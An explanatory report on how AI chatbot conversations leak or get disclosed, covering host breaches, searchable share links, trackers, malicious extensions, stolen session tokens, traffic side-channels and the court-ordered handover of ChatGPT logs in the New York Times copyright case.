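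Dragos did not name the hosts, but two companies have admitted to break-ins of their own. At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access key while working on public code. Somebody used the key to download saved samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days in June and July, and searched them for passwords and other credentials. This is the clearest case of stored conversations being stolen. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was running without its full security settings, and for about 18 days could read requests to one model as the server processed them.

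OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many model hosts, dropped three of those hosts in response to the study. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company withdrew zero-retention status from 125 connections to particular models, some as a precaution, and that the study found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three dropped hosts are the three that had break-ins.

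The role of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, is in dispute. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as a company whose systems exposed confidential data to unidentified parties, even when users had opted out of storage. MiniMax's own account, summarised in the Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), is more limited. The company says its security software copied web addresses from some prompts into a log and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. By that account, MiniMax still kept part of what some customers had asked it not to keep, but it says it found no sign that outsiders had received the prompts or replies.

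### Are small apps weaker, or do researchers just study them more?

The best evidence that small apps are weaker comes from Harry, who wrote a tool that scans apps for the Firebase mistake. Malwarebytes reports that he found it in 103 of 200 iOS apps. Most incidents become public one at a time, so nobody knows how many similar apps are secure, but extra attention from researchers can't explain a failure rate of about half. The rate may not hold for all AI apps because it depends on how Harry picked the 200, and there is no matching figure for large providers. Providers that run their own servers can't make this mistake, but they can make others.

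The record overrepresents flaws that are easy to find. One person with a scanning tool can check hundreds of small apps for a known error, while the October flaw in ChatGPT took a skilled team to find and involved a chain of separate weaknesses. But researchers are also drawn to large providers, because finding flaws there brings rewards and publicity. Many small apps may never be examined carefully, so their more complicated flaws probably go unreported.

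The Firebase error exposed millions of people's chat histories at once to anyone who knew where to look, while the October flaw exposed one account at a time, and only if the attacker could get the owner to open a link. A flaw like this in ChatGPT puts more people at risk in principle, but an attacker has to work much harder to get each person's chats.

A company's size is only a rough guide to how well it protects stored conversations. DeepSeek had one of the most downloaded apps in the world when Wiz found its open database, and Codeway claims more than 300 employees. Small wrapper apps probably make more basic errors than larger companies do, but no study has put both groups through the same tests, and the evidence doesn't support a broader conclusion.

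Regardless of these counts, a wrapper app gives an attacker more places to try, because at least two companies handle its users' messages, or three if the developer uses a service like OpenRouter. This would be true even if each company were as secure as OpenAI.

### Evidence of harm

The misuse researchers have observed involves credentials. Thieves searched Together AI's prompt samples for them and tried the keys that Dragos had planted. Credentials are a practical target because software can pick keys out of millions of prompts and test them automatically. At the rate Khanmohammadi and colleagues found in WildChat, a million conversations containing code would include roughly 400 different real keys.

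The Dragos study is strong evidence that attackers want credentials but weak evidence that they want nothing else, because its method partly determines the result. A planted key raises an alarm when someone uses it, but a stolen diagnosis or an account of an affair does not. If a blackmailer had copied the messages in Codeway's database, the victims might have had no way to tell where the information came from.

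For the same reason, a statement that nobody has confirmed malicious access is only mildly reassuring. To rule out theft, a company needs complete records of who read the data, and a company that left its database unsecured may not have kept them. The three model hosts had also seen no sign of theft before Dragos contacted them, even though theft had occurred.

Some people would count the exposure itself as harm. The OECD entry, whose text an AI system generated, treats the Bondu case as a violation of children's privacy, although it cites no evidence that a thief read the logs. This is reasonable for conversations between a child and a toy, because a parent who learns of the flaw can't find out whether someone had already used it to read the conversations. But a count of "incidents" then mixes cases in which criminals used stolen data with cases in which a researcher looked briefly and the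 company fixed the problem the same day.

OpenRouter says it notified all customers who might have been affected, but those customers are largely developers and companies. People who typed messages into apps built on OpenRouter would learn of the theft only if the apps' developers passed on the warning, so many may never hear about it.

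## How do conversations leak without a break-in at the company that holds them?

Users' conversations can leak even if the provider secures its own systems. Users publish some by accident, and others leak through the web page, the browser or a stolen login. Someone watching the network can also sometimes work out what a conversation is about without decrypting it.

### Public links

Suppose the nurse wants to show her union representative the chatbot's advice about her appeal. When she clicks Share, the provider copies the conversation to a new web page with a long, random address. The page's only protection is that a stranger couldn't guess the address. Anyone who has it can open the page without logging in.

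Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from one page to the next. If the representative pastes the nurse's link into a public forum, a crawler may follow it, and the search engine may add the linked page to its index, the list it searches when someone types a query.

Providers have two ways to keep shared conversations out of search results. A "noindex" instruction on the page tells search engines not to list it, and a file called robots.txt tells crawlers not to open it. *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why a robots.txt Disallow Is Not a Noindex* (Fernandez, 2026) explains that using both can backfire, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page to read the noindex instruction. The search engine can still list the address if it finds the link elsewhere, and anyone who clicks on it can read the conversation. The trade publication Search Engine Journal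 found both settings on Claude's shared pages on 27 July 2026, just after hundreds of Claude chats had turned up in search results.

Three other services had similar trouble in 2025:

| Service | How chats became public | Notice to the user | Reported scale | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, June 2025 | User posted to a public feed | Nothing appears unless the user posts it | Unknown | Meta added a warning |
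| ChatGPT, summer 2025 | User created a link and ticked a box | The chat could appear in web searches | From 4,500 to almost 100,000 | OpenAI removed the box |
| Grok, August 2025 | User clicked Share | No warning about publication | More than 370,000 | xAI announced nothing at the time |
| Claude, July 2026 | User created a link, which then appeared somewhere public | "Anyone with the link" can view the chat | At least 200 | Chats disappeared from search results, but many links still worked |

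Of the users whose shared chats appeared in search results, ChatGPT's had agreed to the most. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced by Search Engine Land, they had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box to make it searchable. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* suggests that some people tick such boxes without reading them. OpenAI withdrew the option, asked search engines to remove the chats and admitted that it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

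*Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Grok's share button published links to users' chats on Grok's website, where search engines could find them, without giving users a choice. The chats included medical questions and at least one password. Two users Forbes contacted hadn't known their chats were public.

Meta's app had a public feed called Discover, where people posted medical and tax records, home addresses and confessions of affairs, according to Thurrott. Meta said that posting took several steps, but the Mozilla Foundation argued in *Meta* (2025) that the app didn't make clear when a chat was going public. Meta then added a warning against sharing personal information, and the feed seemed to show mostly images and video, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* (2025).

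Anthropic said that Claude users control what they share, and that search engines can find a shared link only after someone posts it where the engines can see it (Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026)). The exposed chats included CVs, health questions and, reportedly, the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Some were only weeks old (the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026)). Yet after an earlier case in 2025, Anthropic had told Forbes that it blocked search engines' crawlers, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*.

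Someone who sends a link to one person hasn't knowingly agreed to make it searchable by everyone, even if Anthropic's account is accurate. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* notes that Claude gave no clear warning about search engines. The ChatGPT case suggests that a warning wouldn't have prevented every mistake. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026) recommended distinguishing between an address that nobody can guess and a page that requires a login. Anthropic tells users that it can't limit a public link to particular people.

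Removing a page from search results doesn't take it offline. Nolan (2026) found in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that many of the Claude links still opened after Google stopped listing them. The user has to turn off sharing, but that doesn't delete copies that archives or strangers have already saved. These links exposed only the chats their owners had shared, whereas the ChatGPT flaw of October 2026 exposed the private chats of people who merely opened a link.

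### Trackers on the chat page

Most commercial websites load small programs, called trackers, from companies such as Google and Meta. The trackers count visits and measure whether adverts work, and they usually report the page's title and address to those companies. On a chat site, the title is often the chatbot's summary of the conversation, such as "Appealing a written warning".

*Penny for Your Prompts* audited 42 services in May 2026: the 25 general chatbots mentioned earlier and 17 services for education, health or legal help. The researchers opened accounts and recorded everything the browser sent. They asked each general chatbot about the weather and then, in a second chat, for a dentist, and moved between the two chats. They asked the specialised services more sensitive questions, such as ones about anxiety or immigration status.

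Of the 42 services, 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompts. Both counts include iAsk twice because the researchers tested its ordinary and companion modes separately. Google and Meta received most of the titles and prompts leaked by the general chatbots.

A recording of network traffic shows what left the browser, but not which action caused it. The researchers therefore retested nine of the general chatbots in a modified browser that logs each operation a page's scripts carry out. They ran five separate sessions on most of them:

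- They sent a prompt, waited for the answer and closed the browser.
- They sent a prompt and then opened an older conversation.
- They sent a prompt and scrolled through the answer.
- They sent a prompt and clicked an unrelated button.
- They deleted a conversation without sending anything.

If a title went out in the second session but not in the first, opening the older conversation must have triggered the transmission. The browser's log then showed which script had read the title and from where on the page.

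Six of the nine chatbots leaked the title or prompt as soon as the researchers sent a message, and all nine did so when the researchers opened an older conversation. A chatbot may not write the title until after its first reply, so a tracker may not collect it at first. The site treats each conversation as a separate page, so opening one later causes the tracker to report a new visit, this time with the title. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

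Exact prompts leaked in other ways. You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, which trackers routinely collect. On Writesonic and ZenoChat, Microsoft Clarity copied the prompt from the text box. Clarity is a tracker that records visits so that the site's owner can replay them.

A title such as "Appealing a written warning" doesn't identify the nurse. Trackers usually also send a cookie, an identifier stored in the browser, which lets the tracking company link her conversations but doesn't contain her name. Her email address would link all of them to her. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. In eight cases the same company received both the email address and the title or prompt, and in six of those it could match them directly because they arrived in the same request or with the same identifier. AI Lawyer, a legal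 assistant, sent the conversation title and email address together to Meta and the Chinese company ByteDance.

Some services first hash the email address, using a calculation that turns it into a fixed code. This gives little protection against a company that already knows the address, because it can do the same calculation and compare the codes.

The study shows that tracking companies received this information, but not that anyone read it or used it to choose adverts. The researchers think the trackers often collected it inadvertently, by doing what they do on any website. They ran few sessions per service, all from one place in the eastern United States and with all cookies accepted, so someone in Europe who refuses cookies might get a different result.

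Some of the leaks have stopped. ChatGPT and Grok had both sent titles to trackers but removed those trackers before the second test. TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers reported the problem.

*Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared some information with at least one third party, although this could be as little as an internet address. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the full text of conversations to Clarity. In the chatbots' private modes, the researchers saw no conversation content or user identity reach a third party.

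IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* warns that trackers can also receive a conversation's web address. The address reveals the text only if anyone who has the address can open the page. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner argues that, on the institute's own evidence, only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity could expose conversations this way. ndurner also quotes the researchers' statement that they have no evidence of trackers reading conversations.

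### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to the browser, such as blocking adverts. Many extensions have permission to read and change the pages a user visits. Encryption doesn't stop these extensions from reading a conversation, because the browser has to decrypt the conversation to display it.

The best-documented case is Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with 6 million users that promised to protect their privacy. Koi Security, which sells tools for detecting harmful extensions, examined its code. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of several other chatbots, the extension added its own script to the page. The script replaced the browser functions that pages use to exchange data with servers, so every prompt and reply passed through the extension's code. The extension then sent copies to Urban VPN's servers, even when the VPN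 was off. Users could stop this only by uninstalling the extension.

The collection began on 9 July 2025 with an update that browsers installed automatically. Koi found the same code in three other extensions from the same publisher, and together the four had just over 8 million users on Chrome and Edge. That total counts everyone who had installed one, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them used a chatbot.

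Urban VPN did disclose some of this. Its setup screen said it processed "ChatAI communication" to protect the user, and its privacy policy said it disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". It also shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. But people who had installed the extension before the July update never saw the new setup screen. Google and Microsoft had given all but one of the publisher's listings a "Featured" badge, and The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) points out that users may take this badge as a sign that an extension is safe.

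The problem continued after Koi's report. VPNCentral's *Malicious Browser Extensions Target ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek* describes research by the security company G DATA, which found that a later version of Urban VPN contained code that targeted conversations. Another extension, Smart Sidebar, captured ChatGPT and DeepSeek chats.

### Stolen logins

An extension like Urban VPN can copy only what passes through the browser while the extension is installed, but someone who gets into the account can read the whole conversation history, including chats from years ago that the user never deleted.

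Thieves often get logins from infostealers, malware that searches a computer for saved passwords and other credentials. Infostealers also take session tokens, which websites give to browsers after login so that users don't have to enter their password on every page. A thief who loads a valid token into another browser is logged in without the password or the code from the user's phone.

Okta, a company that sells login security, analysed stolen data that criminals had released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. One belonged to someone who had downloaded a copy of a strategy game with an infostealer hidden inside. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens in the data from 404 of the computers (about 7%), and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found thousands of encrypted tokens, mostly from OpenAI.

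Okta says that most of the computers held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting general Google logins, which open Gmail as well as Gemini. Okta didn't try to use the tokens, so some of the unexpired ones may no longer have worked.

Larger counts cover either passwords alone or many kinds of account. IBM's security researchers reported about 300,000 stolen ChatGPT logins in February 2026, according to IT Brew (2026). The security company Group-IB had found at least 225,000 for sale between January and October 2023 (SC Media's *ChatGPT credentials snagged by infostealers on 225K infected devices*). The two companies may have counted differently, so these figures don't establish a trend. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers all kinds of account, counts 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026.

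None of these counts measures how often thieves read the chats. In Okta's examples, the thieves wanted to use AI at someone else's expense, and one theft cost an organisation nearly $1 million. But a thief could also read the chat history without a further break-in. Ryan Anschutz, who leads IBM's incident response team in North America, told IT Brew that an intruder could quietly watch a company's prompts to learn what it was developing.

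A newer kind of session token works only on the device that received it, so a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support too.

### Encrypted traffic

An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can't read a properly encrypted conversation, but they can see how much data passes and when. Chatbots reveal more this way than most websites do because they send their answers as they write them, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

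The usual encryption adds a fixed amount to each piece of data:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

A long word produces a larger packet than a short one. The gaps between packets also vary, partly because models generate some words faster than others. Answers about the same subject tend to produce similar patterns, which software can learn to recognise.

McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) tested at Microsoft whether software could recognise a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested it on versions of the question it hadn't seen. For 17 of the models, the software scored above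 97% on a measure that rewards finding more of the target conversations and raising fewer false alarms.

A real observer would have to find a few such conversations among millions. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well the software would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, it could find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. Looking for more of them made it much less reliable on some models. When it found half of the targets on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, only 10.5% of the conversations it flagged were about money laundering. At that rate, among 10 million unrelated conversations and 1,000 targets, the observer would correctly flag 500 and wrongly flag about 4,300.

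The estimate of no false alarms is fragile because a single one would have cut the projected accuracy of the software's flags from 100% to about 19%, even if the software had been tested on all 11,716 unrelated questions. The experiment also covered only one topic and single questions, and an observer would need to collect training examples for each model. But long conversations and repeated observation of the same person could make the attack more effective. The software identifies only a topic and doesn't recover the words, although McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research that used token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of a chatbot's answers.

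Providers can disguise the pattern by adding random text to each piece, sending several tokens together or inserting fake packets. In the Microsoft tests, random text reduced the score for GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or still think this probably removes the practical risk from current attack methods. That is plausible because, when the target conversations are rare, even a small increase in false alarms can outnumber the correct results. Fake packets had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic.

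The two researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. By November, several other providers had declined to make changes or hadn't replied.

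## Can courts order companies to keep and hand over millions of users' conversations?

In the United States, courts can, and a federal court in New York has ordered OpenAI to do both. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using the newspaper's articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and book authors filed similar suits, and in 2025 a judicial panel combined many of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence in the combined case, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her rulings.

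The publishers say ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles, and they want conversation logs to show how often. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. OpenAI wants to show that people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than reading the publishers' articles. Both sides therefore need evidence from the conversations of people who aren't part of the lawsuit.

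### The order to keep deleted chats

Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other during a stage called discovery. A company that is sued must therefore stop deleting records likely to be relevant, even before a judge orders it to. The news organisations suing OpenAI say in a later motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that they reminded the company of this duty in January 2024 and asked for a court order a year later. OpenAI replied that it had no technology for saving only the conversations that mentioned the news organisations' work.

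On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang issued a preservation order, a court order not to delete records that may be evidence. It required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted.

Suppose the nurse had deleted her chat about the disciplinary letter in June 2025. It would have disappeared from her screen, but under the order OpenAI had to move it to a separate store rather than erase it within 30 days, as it normally would. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that only a small legal and security team could open that store, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI could obey the order without breaking its own terms because its deletion promise has an exception for records it must keep by law. That exception applied to almost every consumer for more than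 four months.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It also covered developers who used OpenAI's programming interface without zero data retention, so it could affect people who used those developers' apps and had never opened an OpenAI account. Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt. Developers with zero data retention were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. Willison thought the order might drive other paying developers to OpenAI's competitors.

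Judge Stein upheld OpenAI's duty to preserve user logs in June 2025 (Law360, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders*, 2025). The two sides later agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests sent from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI must also keep new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the user is. Many of these domains have names that sound like news sites.

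### The conflict with European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and UK law is similar. A company can refuse if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data, but an order from a New York judge isn't enough. It can also refuse if it needs the data for legal claims. That exception gave OpenAI an argument for keeping some conversations, but it is harder to apply to every European user's deleted chats for months, because the GDPR also limits companies to the data they need.

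Under the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, although a company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. But the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't take away an American judge's power to order it. A company that operates in both the EU and the US can therefore face legal demands that it can't fully satisfy.

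OpenAI's public Q&A included the question of whether the preservation order violated the GDPR, but OpenAI did not answer it directly. The company said it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the publishers' demand didn't match its privacy standards. The October agreement then removed most European conversations from the dispute, apparently before either judge had to resolve the conflict. The exemption depends on where a request came from, so it would cover an American using ChatGPT in Paris but not a French tourist in New York.

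### Which logs the publishers could see

A preservation order only requires a company to keep records. The publishers also wanted to read some, and in May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, which they later reduced to 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted this as a first step but reserved the right to ask for more. This sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It left out conversations from business and education accounts and the programming interface.

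The publishers expected the agreement to give them all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI said it had only offered a pool in which to search for relevant ones. On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after de-identification. She refused to reconsider in early December and told OpenAI to give the book authors the same logs.

Federal rules limit discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers how important the evidence is, how much is at stake, what each side can afford and which side has access to the information. It then asks whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

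OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal to Judge Stein that more than 99.99% of the conversations had no specific connection to the case. It relied on the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their claims, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Judge Wang answered that conversations without copied text were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. This is a strong answer, because when a company argues that most uses of its product are harmless, records of those uses are evidence on that point.

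OpenAI accepted that ordinary conversations had some general relevance but said nobody needed to read them. It proposed searching for key terms and for runs of words that also appeared in the publishers' work, and handing over only the matches. For everything else, classifiers would label each conversation's subject, so both sides could count types of use without seeing the text. Judge Wang had recommended classifiers in May 2025 for logs from the programming interface. OpenAI said the publishers had never explained why the plan wouldn't work. But a search for matching words might have missed close paraphrases, and the publishers would have had to trust labels they couldn't check against the conversations.

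OpenAI's other main argument was that users had no chance to object. It cited a 2010 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, about thousands of wiretapped conversations involving hundreds of innocent people. The court said the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations. It also said a protective order, which limits who may see records and for what use, did not sufficiently protect the people recorded because the other side would still see everything.

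Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's objections on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Judge Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance. He pointed to the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that he distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT users had submitted their messages voluntarily. Submitting a message voluntarily does differ from being secretly recorded, but people who send a message to OpenAI don't usually expect a newspaper's lawyers to read it.

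Judge Stein also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring Judge Wang to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she had rejected it, as Belanger reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026). OpenAI had cited a federal rule requiring judges to limit discovery when a less burdensome source is available. That rule would help OpenAI only if a search would have given the publishers the same information, and Judge Wang thought they needed the full sample.

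The ruling has limits as a precedent. Other courts don't have to follow it, and Judge Stein didn't decide whether Judge Wang's order was the best choice. He decided only that she was allowed to make it, because he could overturn the order only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law.

The same judge had earlier refused to make The New York Times hand over logs of its own AI use. The newspaper would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for privileged material, meaning confidential communications that the law keeps out of evidence (Susskind, 2026, *Discoverability of AI Data*). The court estimated that this would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million, and it found the logs irrelevant to the central issue.

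OpenAI called the two rulings inconsistent. The difference in relevance explains part of the result, but the newspaper's burden was also easier to measure than the users', because the newspaper could estimate what its review would cost. Checking 20 million ChatGPT conversations at the same pace would take about 325,000 hours, and the users who wrote them weren't in court to request that review.

### Redactions, 88 million more logs and a request for sanctions

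OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. At a hearing a month later, Judge Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). She said the company had added layers to its usual redaction tool until the data was unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

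Ten days before the hearing, Judge Stein had relied on de-identification as one of the protections for users. Judge Wang's objection doesn't contradict that ruling, because it was to the extra layers and not to removing names. But it shows the limits of the protection, because software that removes every detail that might identify someone also removes much of the evidence.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate a filter meant to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They may therefore contain more copying than later conversations. OpenAI argued that the 78 million came from the same body of data as the first sample and added nothing new. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT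 conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the judge told the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the logs, and that they were due to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference.

The case now involved three main collections of ChatGPT logs, which are easy to confuse:

| Logs | Dates | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Chats kept under the preservation order | April to September 2025 | OpenAI still held them in October 2025 and said it would not hand them over "at this time" |
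| Sample of 20 million | December 2022 to November 2024 | OpenAI gave them to the publishers, first in December 2025 |
| Further 88 million | Before OpenAI's filter | Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand them over in March 2026 |

In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say the company told the court for two years that it couldn't readily search its logs for their articles, although it had already built tools to do so. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting some after the preservation order. By their account, OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the 20 million sample because it had deleted them.

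These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the case. But if OpenAI could have searched the logs all along, much of the loss of privacy may have been unnecessary. OpenAI's statement that it couldn't pick out relevant conversations made it harder to limit the preservation order to them and led both sides to work from a large sample.

The publishers want Judge Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to tell the jury that ChatGPT reproduced their work systematically. Under federal rules, a court can impose the harshest penalties for lost data, such as telling a jury to assume the data was damaging to the company, only if the company destroyed it to keep it from the other side. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Judge Wang asked for a timetable for written arguments. No ruling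 seems to have followed by early November. The publishers were also waiting for a decision on whether the copyright claims can be decided without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The publishers argue that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete the chat, which makes deleted chats some of the best evidence. If a court punishes OpenAI for deleting them on its normal schedule, other providers will have a reason to stop deleting chats as soon as someone sues them. Their users' chats could then be kept longer than promised without any judge having considered the users' privacy.

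### Does removing identifiers protect the users?

OpenAI told the court that its de-identification process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or confidential source code. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in about 21% of donated conversations, even with names masked. At that rate, the sample of 20 million conversations would include more than four million with health data, although the donors may not be representative of ChatGPT users.

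On whether a reader could work out who wrote the conversations, OpenAI cited a well-known case from 2006, when America Online published the searches of 650,000 people without their names and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. That release kept each person's searches together, so a reader could combine clues from several searches, but the ChatGPT sample mostly doesn't keep a person's conversations together. If it was a simple random draw from 20 billion conversations, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. A user with 75 conversations, the median in Zaman and Hoque's study, would have about a 7% chance of appearing in the sample and less than a 0.3% chance of appearing more than once.

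The high success rates in some of the re-identification experiments described earlier, such as the one on Hacker News users, are therefore a poor guide to this sample, because the agent had many posts by each person. The small test on masked ChatGPT conversations in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* is a closer match, and the agent named only one person in it. These results suggest that a reader couldn't identify most people in the sample but could identify some from a single detailed conversation. A colleague of the nurse might recognise her from the dispute she described, even with every name removed.

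The restrictions on access probably protect users more than the redactions do. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. The court could also punish a lawyer who misused the logs, whereas anyone could download America Online's file. But the publishers' lawyers and experts can still read strangers' conversations.

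### What users outside the case could do

The publishers demanded the logs from OpenAI, so users had no automatic right to be heard. A user could ask to intervene, which means joining the lawsuit to protect their interest in it. To intervene as of right, they would have to show that the case could harm that interest and that no existing party adequately represented it. The second is hard to show when OpenAI is already arguing for its users' privacy.

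In June 2025, Judge Wang rejected a request to intervene from a ChatGPT user who argued that the preservation order amounted to a nationwide mass surveillance programme. She replied that ordering a private company to keep data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. Europeans can also complain to their national privacy regulator, which can investigate a provider but can't overrule a court in New York.

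In practice, users depend on the provider to object for them, and providers respond differently. OpenAI fought the handover, though it also had its own reasons to keep evidence from the publishers. Microsoft agreed to share 8.1 million Copilot logs in the same litigation. In a separate case brought by music publishers, Anthropic offered a sample of five million records of prompts and replies. Judge Wang cited that case when she ordered OpenAI to produce its logs.

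Account type affected whether users' conversations were kept and handed over more than anything users could do afterwards. The preservation order and the sample of 20 million conversations both excluded enterprise customers and developers with zero data retention. The nurse, writing from a personal account at home, had neither option.

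## Can a person's own conversations be used against them?

In the United States they can, and the user has few ways to stop it. The publishers in the copyright case wanted millions of conversations and didn't need to know who had written them. Police, prosecutors and opponents in a lawsuit usually want one person's, and they have three main ways to get them:

- Police or prosecutors can serve a warrant or subpoena on the provider.
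- Police can search the user's phone or computer.
- The other side in a lawsuit can demand the conversations from the user during discovery.

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

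Searching a person's device can be the simplest way for police to get their AI conversations. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave police a passcode and agreed to a search of the phone. Without needing OpenAI's help, police found ChatGPT conversations on the phone about the consequences of smashing windshields.

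Discovery covers records that a party controls, even if another company stores them. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) cites a 2008 ruling that made the city of Detroit authorise the release of text messages held by its pager company. The article argues that the same reasoning applies to a chat history that a user can access and export. If the nurse sued her hospital, its lawyers could therefore ask her for the chat about the disciplinary letter.

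This has already happened to a teenager, known in court records as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about his father's remark that he would get a million-dollar settlement. A partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

Occasionally the provider itself reports a user to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend, according to a police affidavit that TechSpot cites. The user pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

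### What the Stored Communications Act protects

The main US law on this subject is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' stored communications, with some exceptions. A user can consent to disclosure, and the government can demand the data through the proper legal process. The Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, so courts have stopped litigants from using subpoenas to get people's emails and private messages from providers.

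Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots. It applies to companies that let users send or receive electronic communications, and to companies that store or process data for the public. Congress wrote these definitions long before today's chatbots existed, and it isn't obvious that a message is a "communication" if no other person receives it.

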